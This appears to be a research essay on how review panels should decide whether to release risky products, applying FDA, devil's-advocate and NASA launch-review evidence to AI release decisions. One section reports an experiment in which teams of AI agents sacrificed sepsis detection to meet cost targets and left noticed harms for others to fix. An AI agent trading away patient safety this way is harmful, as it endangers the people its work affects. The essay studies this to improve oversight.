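Even a clearly worded question can favour one answer. The Celebrex committee voted on whether the data demonstrated that the drug was safe. One member voted no but added that the data did not show it to be unsafe either. If the question had been whether the data demonstrated a danger, he would presumably have voted no again, but that vote would have favoured the drug. Whoever writes the question can therefore affect the result even if the members and the evidence stay the same.

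### The dispute over the "gladiator vote"

Robert Califf, who headed the FDA until January 2025, disliked what he called the "gladiator vote", a yes-or-no verdict on a single product. He wanted committees to discuss the issues more fully and put less weight on the outcome (Eglovitch, 2023). Pink Sheet reported that he also preferred meetings on broad questions that affect many products, because a decision on one product needs that wider context. A binary vote does hide the difference between a member who is barely persuaded and one who is certain, and it can draw attention away from members' reasons.

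Some of Califf's own officials disagreed, arguing that votes make a committee's deliberations clearer (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie argued that a vote forces members to make the same choice the agency faces and helps hold the agency to account. Members can still explain their votes in detail. Lurie suspected that the reluctance to hold votes came from a wish to avoid controversy when the FDA goes against its advisers. Support for voting was not limited to critics of drug companies, since industry representatives also defended it at the FDA's 2024 listening session, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committees*.

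In a 2024 survey described in Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, 95% of 414 current and former FDA advisory committee members wanted a vote on benefits and risks whenever a committee considers an application. One wrote that voting forces quiet members to take a position and explain it. Others worried that the FDA might word questions to get the answer it wanted. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and the firm that ran the survey prepares companies for these meetings, but neither fact easily explains so large a majority.

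Letting members vote on a scale would answer part of Califf's objection. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered having members score each question from one to nine. It found the idea intriguing but too novel and formal, and preferred to make members resolve their uncertainty. A body reviewing an AI release could ask each member for both a yes-or-no vote and an estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe.

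FDA committees still vote, and in July 2026 one voted 8–6, with one abstention, to add two peptides to a list of drugs that pharmacies may prepare in bulk (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, 2026). Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that substantive evidence of the peptides' benefits and safety was lacking. The vote showed everyone how divided the panel was, though it did not prevent a doubtful recommendation.

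### Written judgments, simultaneous votes and recorded reasons

Simultaneous voting has the best support of any practice considered here, and it takes almost no effort. A panel that votes on several questions should also hide the results until it has voted on every question, since members who see the first tally can guess how the next vote will go.

The case for private written judgments before discussion is less direct, because none of the FDA studies tested them, but there is evidence that people influence one another well before they vote. Each reviewer could write down the probability that the system is unsafe, the main reasons, and what evidence would change their mind. Someone outside the panel could then circulate the reasons but not the probabilities. This fits Chan and Markou's advice to share information while withholding judgments until the vote. It also means that everyone has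 seen a reviewer's concerns even if that reviewer speaks last. People may cling to a position once they have written it down, though a probability is easier to revise than a yes or a no. Comparing the first judgments with the final votes would show whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind, and in which direction.

Reviewers should also write down the reasons for their final vote before they see the result, so that they cannot adjust their reasons to fit it. When FDA members voted aloud, many gave no reasons, and those who did often mentioned a single point without explaining why it was decisive. Reviewers can also use the written record to state conditions, such as approving a model only for a small group of users, so that nobody later counts their vote as support for releasing it to everyone.

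## Assigned critics compared with genuine dissenters

Written judgments can reveal disagreement only where it exists. If all seven reviewers think a model is safe, their notes will agree and nobody has much reason to keep looking for faults. The traditional remedy is an assigned critic, or devil's advocate.

An assigned critic may find a fault that the others missed, and members who must answer an objection may look at the evidence again. The role also protects the critic, since colleagues have little reason to resent someone for doing what the chair asked. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a mistaken challenge makes it easier for other people to disagree. But everyone knows that the critic is playing a part, and researchers disagree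 about how much that matters.

### Early experiments on business strategy

Management researchers first tested assigned critics as an aid to corporate planning. They usually compared this method with the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing strategic decisions on analyses and proposals by staff experts. Participants read about a company and received the experts' plan, either alone or with a critique. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, they received a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

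Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared assigned critics and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. In groups with assigned critics, some members wrote a recommendation and the others attacked it. In groups using dialectical inquiry, the others wrote a counterplan. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) reported in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their own members, whereas consensus groups did not.

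Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments also favoured the assigned critic over the expert approach. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude that both conflict methods improve on expert-based approaches.

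Planned criticism is often better than none, although it is less clear why. The conflict methods also made groups write down their assumptions and work through them in a fixed order, which might help even without a critic. The plans were for companies in a case study, so they could not be checked against later outcomes. The comparison groups had no organised opposition, so the comparison does not show whether a genuine dissenter would have done better than an assigned critic.

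### Identical arguments with different labels

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which Nemeth and her colleagues compared assigned critics with genuine dissenters. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from three other participants. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was the third person's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both conditions, so only the label could explain a difference in the results. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

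Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for the view they already held. If reviewers of an AI model react the same way, they could leave a meeting more confident in a bad decision than if nobody had criticised it.

Participants in that experiment did not know the critic's own opinion, and a critic who is known to believe the argument might be more effective. Nemeth and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. This time they measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. The genuine dissenter outperformed all three devil's advocates.

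The result for the critic who believed the argument suggests that a company can make a sincere sceptic less effective by giving her the title of devil's advocate, because her colleagues can then treat her objections as part of an exercise. Nemeth argues that real belief in another view stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

Because the researchers controlled the arguments, this is good evidence that the label itself matters. But they measured thoughts and solutions rather than a group's decision. They also gave the critic a fixed script, which removed one of the main reasons to appoint a critic: to have someone who can spend a week searching the test results for something everyone else has missed.

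### Genuine disagreement in working groups

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied groups whose members talked to each other. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how much each group sought out information that supported the option it already favoured. Groups with differing opinions searched in a less one-sided way, and real disagreement reduced the bias more than appointing a critic did. Confidence explained part of the effect, presumably because people who feel sure see little point in reading evidence against their choice.

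A more balanced search does not always lead to a better decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three students a task with a right answer, which was to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But every member knew all three of the best candidate's bad points and only three of the good ones, so most people began by preferring somebody else. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can find the best option only by combining what its members know separately. An AI release review could face the same problem if a security tester, a biologist and an engineer each know of a different weakness that seems tolerable on its own.

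The researchers asked the students for their first choices and used these to form the groups.

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Mixed, with nobody right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Mixed, with one member right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group of like-minded students compared their preferences, saw that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any of the information.

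Having a member who favoured the right answer helped much more than disagreement alone. But few students picked the best candidate at first, so the experimenters could not assign them fully at random, and those students may have been better judges to begin with. The gain from disagreement alone was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

That gain is not possible in a yes-or-no vote, because two members who disagree cannot both be wrong. The gain matters when reviewers can choose among a full release, a restricted release, more safeguards and a delay. The experiment also required unanimity, so the majority had to deal with a dissenter it could have outvoted under majority rule.

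Other experiments on hidden profiles have had mixed results. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 study, groups with conflicting preferences found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that the information given to participants did not reliably produce the intended disagreement. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, gave 30 groups a version of the pilot task and trained some of them to avoid common mistakes in group discussion. The training made groups discuss more information but did not improve their decisions. Genuine disagreement improved decisions in the untrained groups. Members who disagreed pushed their own candidates harder but judged the evidence more fairly. These results are tentative because each condition had only five groups.

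An assigned critic may be most useful where some disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members already disagreed and that also used a devil's advocate, perhaps because the formal role gave the minority's doubts a regular place in the discussion. A company that has spent months preparing a launch could face a similar temptation to carry on, though persistence is sometimes the right choice.

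Disagreement looks less helpful outside the laboratory. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that work teams with more conflict about their tasks tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and failing teams may simply have more to argue about. But conflict may also do more harm in real teams, because their members have to keep working together, unlike students in an experiment.

The two lines of research contradict each other less than they seem to. The strategy experiments compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an assigned critic with a genuine dissenter. An assigned critic could easily be more useful than no critic but less useful than a genuine dissenter. The remaining disagreement is about whether an assigned critic can do harm by strengthening people's first opinions. That seems most likely when the critic only repeats objections the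 others have already heard, and least likely when the critic brings new evidence.

### The Vatican's devil's advocate

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. For 350 years, according to Denver Catholic's *John Paul II’s saints—and us*, the Church put candidates for sainthood through a kind of trial. An official called the Promoter of the Faith, nicknamed the devil's advocate, raised every objection he could find, and the candidate's supporters bore the burden of proof. In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced the trial with a historical inquiry based on a biography, a change that might seem to offer a natural experiment.

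The number of saints then rose sharply. National Catholic Register's *John Paul the Saint-Maker*, written 25 years after John Paul II's election, credits him with more than 1,300 beatifications, the step before sainthood, and 450 canonisations. That was more canonisations than all his predecessors combined.

The loss of the critic may have contributed, but the same reforms also made approval easier in other ways. *A saint in the family* (Los Angeles Times) reports that John Paul cut the number of miracles needed for canonisation from four to two. *New Laws for the Causes of Saints* (Congregation for the Causes of Saints, 1983) sets out rules for inquiries that bishops would now conduct. John Paul also wanted more saints and encouraged archbishops to suggest candidates. A pope who favoured approval therefore brought about more applications, a lower standard of proof and a weaker critic at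 the same time.

Longer trends also make the comparison harder. Barro, McCleary and McQuoid (2010), in *Economics of Sainthood*, began collecting long-term data on the people the Church had chosen. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, found that John Paul II and Benedict XVI beatified people at a much higher rate than earlier popes, and that beatifications since about 1900 seem to reflect competition from Protestant churches. The rate of canonisation depends strongly on how many beatified people are waiting, so a burst of beatifications can produce more saints years later even if the rules stay the same. Simple totals can also mislead, since a single ceremony can add hundreds of saints. The Washington Examiner's *Martyrs, miracles and the stuff of making saints* notes that in May 2013 Pope Francis canonised more than 800 martyrs from a single massacre.

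The office of Promoter of the Faith survived the reform, but its holder went from being the Church's official opponent to organising the panel. Catholic Family News' *Doubt and Confusion*, which is hostile to the reform, explains that the Promoter gained the additional title of "Prelate Theologian" and the job of choosing the theological consultants and chairing their meetings. Kenneth Woodward, a journalist who wrote a book on the process, argued that it had lost important checks. He may be right, but the number of saints cannot show whether he is, because nobody can independently establish which canonisations were false approvals.

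### A written case against release

The old Promoter of the Faith, unlike a student reading out a script, had a professional duty to oppose candidates for sainthood, and their supporters had to overcome his objections. An AI company could create a similar role by having two teams work from the same evidence, one writing the safety case and the other the strongest case against release. Reviewers would read both before discussing either.

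In their 1999 theoretical article *Advocates*, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked why an organisation would pay two investigators with opposing biases instead of one impartial investigator to examine both sides. They answered that it can be hard to motivate one person to investigate both sides.

Suppose a company will give a model a restricted release unless it learns something new. It will release the model fully if it finds only evidence of safety, and withhold it if it finds only evidence of danger. If it finds both, they cancel out and the release stays restricted. Looking for either kind of evidence takes the same effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company cannot see how hard anyone has looked, so it pays a bonus only when the investigation changes the decision.

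A single investigator who looks for one kind of evidence earns the bonus 40% of the time. If she looks for both kinds, she earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search doubles her work but adds only 8 percentage points, because a second discovery can cancel the first. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, the second would reduce her chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%.

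Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each one only if their side wins. If the opponent searches, an advocate who does nothing never wins, and one who also searches wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. The same bonus is therefore three times as strong an incentive for each advocate to search as it was for the single investigator to do the second search.

The argument depends on three conditions. Rewards must depend on the decision, since a company that can pay people directly for useful evidence may need only one investigator. Advocates may conceal evidence but must not be able to invent it. A log of a model deleting files meets this condition much better than a forecast of what criminals will do with the model next year. Whoever decides must also be able to weigh the two cases fairly.

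In an AI company, the team that writes the safety case and the team that writes the opposing case would probably have unequal incentives. A release could benefit the first team's careers and equity, while the critics might gain nothing by stopping it and annoy their colleagues. Paying the critics for every release they block would correct the imbalance but would tempt them to exaggerate. The critics would also need the same access to the model, the raw test results and enough computing power to run their own tests. Otherwise they could only comment on evidence that the first team had selected.

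This theory concerns the search for evidence, which Nemeth and colleagues deliberately held constant. A critic who is poor at changing minds in a meeting may therefore still be worth having for what they find beforehand. The early strategy experiments provide some support because their critics wrote real critiques, but they had no bonus at stake and no laboratory to search. The paired form remains a reasonable idea that has not been directly tested in release reviews.

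### AI models as critics

An AI model could be a useful critic in a group where junior members are afraid to speak, because it has no career to protect. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received part of the payment. The groups discussed business decisions in an online chat, once without AI and once with a model that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

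Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome when the AI took part. Juniors' average rating of the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. But participants did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether decisions improved. One senior found the AI helpful at first but increasingly ignored it.

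*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 96 people in 24 groups. The two papers' samples appear to overlap, because juniors' safety scores with the AI critic have the same average and spread in both. The second paper therefore does not independently confirm the first. In a new condition intended to protect juniors, they could send private messages that the AI rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors' ratings of how safe they felt fell to 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI, as they watched seniors dismiss their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Across the whole experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

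These results fit Nemeth's account, since an AI critic is about as unlike a sincere colleague as a critic can be. They also suggest that hiding the source of a genuine objection can weaken it. An engineer who has a chatbot raise her doubts may avoid trouble with her manager, but the panel never learns that someone who knows the system is worried.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two larger experiments that measured whether groups got the answer right. It gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor, in which members had to pool what each of them knew to identify the best candidate. Without AI, 32.6% of groups chose the best candidate. With AI, 56.5% did, whether the model addressed the whole group or each member privately. The model was not told which candidate was best.

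This is a substantial effect in a randomised experiment, but the model summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak as well as criticising. The researchers did not test these three functions separately. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to agree. Some of the gain may therefore have come from help in reaching consensus, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge it.

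*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found no such gain in 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator led groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed their decisions. The studies used different tasks, models and instructions, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

If a company used its own model to criticise a release, that model might share training data, and therefore blind spots, with the model under review. Its failure to find a fault would then be weak evidence that there was none.

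### Criticism and responsibility in teams of AI agents

Criticism achieves little if nobody has to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running the same model. One task was to build a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep average costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

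Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally chose less safety than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The researchers tried having agents review one another's work, giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

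Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change anyone's files. Averaged across models, teams with a safety lead caught about 26 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy. Most of the safety lead's effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. In ordinary teams, agents more often left such problems to somebody else.

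The combination also worked best on a second programming task, building a news recommender, but there the evidence that neglected responsibility explained the gap was weaker. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, teams using an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored higher on ethics than a single agent when an independent ethics lead had authority over the team.

An assigned critic can stop once the argument is over, but the safety lead had to make sure that someone fixed the fault. This might matter just as much in human teams, but the experiment tested only Anthropic's models. The goals in the programming tasks conflicted, so a higher safety score meant a worse result on cost or audience. The safety lead made those teams more cautious, which would improve a release review only if the reviewers had been too lenient before.

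## Who carries the burden of proof in a launch review

Naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents because one agent then had both the duty and the power to fix faults. NASA has a similar arrangement for spaceflight, in which certain senior officials judge safety and their funding doesn't come from the programme they review. NASA adopted this system after losing the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both times, engineers had raised concerns and managers had not acted on them.

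### How a flight readiness review works

A flight readiness review is the large meeting at which NASA decides whether a mission should go ahead. In 1986 it followed a chain of smaller reviews, according to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). Each contractor first certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. NASA's project managers endorsed those certificates, and then the manager of the whole shuttle programme reviewed them. The head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. A mission management team took over for the last 48 hours and dealt with any new problems.

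The review ends with a poll. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that hundreds of people attended one shuttle review, where about 20 senior officials voted "go" or "no go". Officials also sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness, and the news site Spaceflight Now notes that two of them declined to concur when they signed the 2006 certificate. NASA's administrator can make the final decision, regardless of the majority's vote.

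Any NASA employee can also file a formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) explain the procedure to NASA engineers in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*. The two sides first agree on what is in dispute. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal, level by level, up to the administrator, and NASA bans retaliation. An older version of the rules, in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required managers to document their decision, give it to the dissenter and add it to the programme's records. For crewed flights, officials present and reconcile any remaining formal dissents at the NASA readiness review.

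The dissent procedure applies only after someone has made a decision, and dissenters are expected to bring a well-supported argument. This is reasonable for most disputes, since managers can't stop work for every hunch. But an engineer who is worried because data are missing may not have one.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints against hot gas with rubber O-rings. Since 1982, NASA had classified the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On some flights, gas had eroded the rings or blown soot past them.

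On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst soot leak so far. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. That evening they held a telephone conference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

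Officials from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, challenged this advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering official there, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that such a rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

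They also had a technical objection, because a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the seals from both flights, replied that the leak on the colder flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Around ten engineers were in the room with four senior managers, including Lund. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed among themselves to recommend the launch.

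When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read the new recommendation. A NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, without success.

Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, took the dispute no higher because they considered it a matter for their level and thought they had resolved it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The launch director, the shuttle programme manager and the head of spaceflight all told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had. Different members on the final review would have changed little that morning, because the objection never reached it.

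### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Boisjoly testified that engineers at a readiness review normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund gave the same explanation for changing his mind. He was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, and now he found himself looking for proof that the motor would fail. He said he did not realise until days later that "the roles kind of switched."

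The engineers could not have met that burden. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the day of the disaster, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. But Thiokol's managers could not have proved that the launch was safe either, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. When they recommended launching, they conceded that the data were inconclusive.

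The same inconclusive data can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose reviewers agree that a launch has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and require 95% certainty as proof. They will stop the launch if the applicant must prove it safe, because they are only 80% sure that it is. They will allow it if critics must prove it unsafe, because they are only 20% sure of that. The burden of proof determines the decision whenever the probability of danger is between 5% and 95%. The wording of the FDA committee's question about Celebrex could have decided the committee's vote in the same way.

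Reviewers who compared the harm of a false approval with the harm of a false rejection would reach the same decision however the question was worded. Requiring 95% certainty that a launch is safe makes sense if they think a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Requiring 95% certainty that it is unsafe before delaying it makes sense only if they think a delay is 19 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Presumably nobody at Thiokol believed that, but the managers acted as if they did.

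The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason, however, said that Marshall's criticism had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many earlier flights. All the witnesses were testifying after a disaster and had reasons to remember the evening in their own favour. But Boisjoly and Lund, who ended up on opposite sides of the decision, agreed that the burden of proof had moved, so that part of the account is fairly reliable.

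### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She put much less weight on the eve of the launch and argued that the decisive mistakes came earlier. When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided the joint still had enough margin, and flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, so the next, slightly worse case seemed acceptable too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that people on the eve of the launch were mostly following NASA's usual rules, under which an argument without numbers was weak.

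Much of the commission's evidence fits her account. In 1985 Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system NASA used to track faults across flights. In its chapter on the joint's history, the commission writes that managers "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Even the main chart Boisjoly presented that evening set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

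The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If pressure from a customer changed the decision, a reviewer who did not depend on that customer might have prevented the disaster. If Vaughan is right, an independent reviewer who arrived that evening would have found a file showing that everyone had already accepted O-ring damage. Asking for proof of safety would also have helped less, because people in the programme believed they already had it.

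The explanations are compatible, though. Two weeks earlier, Thiokol and NASA had certified the boosters as ready, so a delay may have seemed like the unusual step that needed justifying. That would help explain how the burden of proof could shift without Lund noticing. But normalisation alone does not explain why Thiokol's managers backed their engineers at first and changed their minds only after Marshall's officials objected.

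### Columbia and independent technical authority

In January 2003, insulating foam fell off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the shuttle's wing. Engineers studying the strike wanted images of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, all of which NASA's managers let lapse. The managers wanted the engineers to show why they needed the images, but the engineers could not show that the damage was serious without them. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, so it had come to seem normal. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

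The board recommended an independent authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them. According to Hyde and colleagues, it wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A project manager could no longer waive a safety constraint alone, as Mulloy had done. NASA first planned to give this power to appointed "warrant holders", but later gave it to the agency's engineering and safety hierarchies. NASA (2013) also traces its formal protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report.

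NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health. According to its governance handbook, NASA (2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from programmes to keep them independent. They aren't fully separate, because NASA's associate administrator oversees both them and the programmes they check.

### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about eight days. Five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. NASA had to decide whether to bring them home in Starliner or have them wait until 2025 for seats on a capsule from Boeing's competitor, SpaceX.

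Boeing said in early August that it was confident in Starliner, but opinion inside NASA was divided. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, later said "The teams were very split" (Inverse, 2024). In an informal poll at a programme meeting, some people were ready to accept a return with the crew aboard, some were opposed, and others might have agreed if they saw more data (SpaceNews, 2024). The meeting made no recommendation, so no one could formally dissent yet.

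Ground tests suggested that heat made a Teflon part inside the thrusters swell and block the propellant. But engineers could not tell how much the crew could use the thrusters on the way home before the thrusters malfunctioned. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the final review, had thought until about a week beforehand that they might find out in time.

On August 24, the readiness review chose to bring Starliner back empty. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) lists the groups Bowersox polled, including the Starliner and space station programmes, flight operations, an independent engineering centre, the three technical authorities and the directors of four NASA field centres. All the groups voted for an empty return. Boeing officials attended the review, but the list includes only NASA organisations. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager, said he was a little surprised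 that the vote was unanimous.

Uncertainty about the seals did not stop the launch in 1986, but uncertainty about the thrusters was the main reason for leaving the astronauts behind in 2024. The burden of proof may explain part of the difference, but NASA also had an alternative, so it had much less to lose by saying no. According to Futurism, Stich said that Boeing was analysing the risk of its one vehicle, whereas NASA also knew its options without Starliner. The reviewers also had weeks rather than one evening, and they had Challenger and Columbia in mind. The head of safety told reporters that he was "hyper-focused" on preventing organisational silence.

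Starliner landed safely in September, and officials said that none of the faults on the way down would have endangered a crew, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). But a single safe landing is very weak evidence that the decision was a false rejection. Even if the chance of losing the crew had been one in 20, which is far too high, the capsule would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Investigators later took a more serious view of a thruster failure on the crew module, which left one backup for that direction of control. Losing the backup too would have killed anyone aboard.

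### What NASA's investigation found

NASA published a report on the Starliner flight in February 2026. An independent team had conducted 66 interviews about how people made decisions, and The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the interviews. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Some thought that forceful people at Boeing and in NASA's crew programme were lobbying for the spacecraft rather than analysing the data. One said that opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

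Several interviewees complained about unprofessional conduct without being asked, and one recalled yelling. In 2024 Stich had told reporters it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". The mission management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that would decide how the crew came home.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". The programme's goal was to have two companies able to carry astronauts, and he said in a NASA statement that the agency had let this goal influence engineering decisions. Isaacman may not be neutral, because he was criticising his predecessors. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) also notes that he had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule. But the investigators finished their report in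 November 2025, before he took office. The people who described an uphill struggle also seem to have been on the side that won, so they had less reason to complain than people who had lost.

The discussion was bad, but most people at NASA still defend the decision that followed. One explanation is that the sceptics did not need the programme's permission to vote no. In 1986 Boisjoly and Thompson could only try to persuade their own managers, who wanted to keep NASA as a customer. In 2024 the chief engineer and the head of safety each had a vote, and the programme did not fund their offices. An objector with an independent vote can keep a question open after losing an argument in a meeting. This explanation is plausible, but one case can't separate the effect of independent votes from the effect of having a SpaceX capsule available.

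However, the technical authorities had not prevented the launch. Thrusters had failed on both Starliner's earlier, uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem, much as it had with the O-rings. Independent reviewers can also come to accept a familiar fault, especially if they see the same file year after year.

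At an AI company, a safety case in principle puts the burden of proof on the developers. Reviewers could check whether that burden has shifted to critics by asking what would happen if nobody produced any more evidence. If the model would still be released on the planned date, the critics carry the burden in practice.

### Judging by accidents

People who learn mainly from disasters such as Challenger and Columbia will overestimate how often an objection is right. In June 2006 NASA reviewed the shuttle Discovery for launch while some of the foam on its tank was still at risk of breaking off. NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted no go. Most of the others voted to fly, and the administrator, Mike Griffin, had the final decision, according to Spaceflight Now. Discovery's flight was the first by a shuttle with a system that NASA had formally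 classed as an unacceptable risk.

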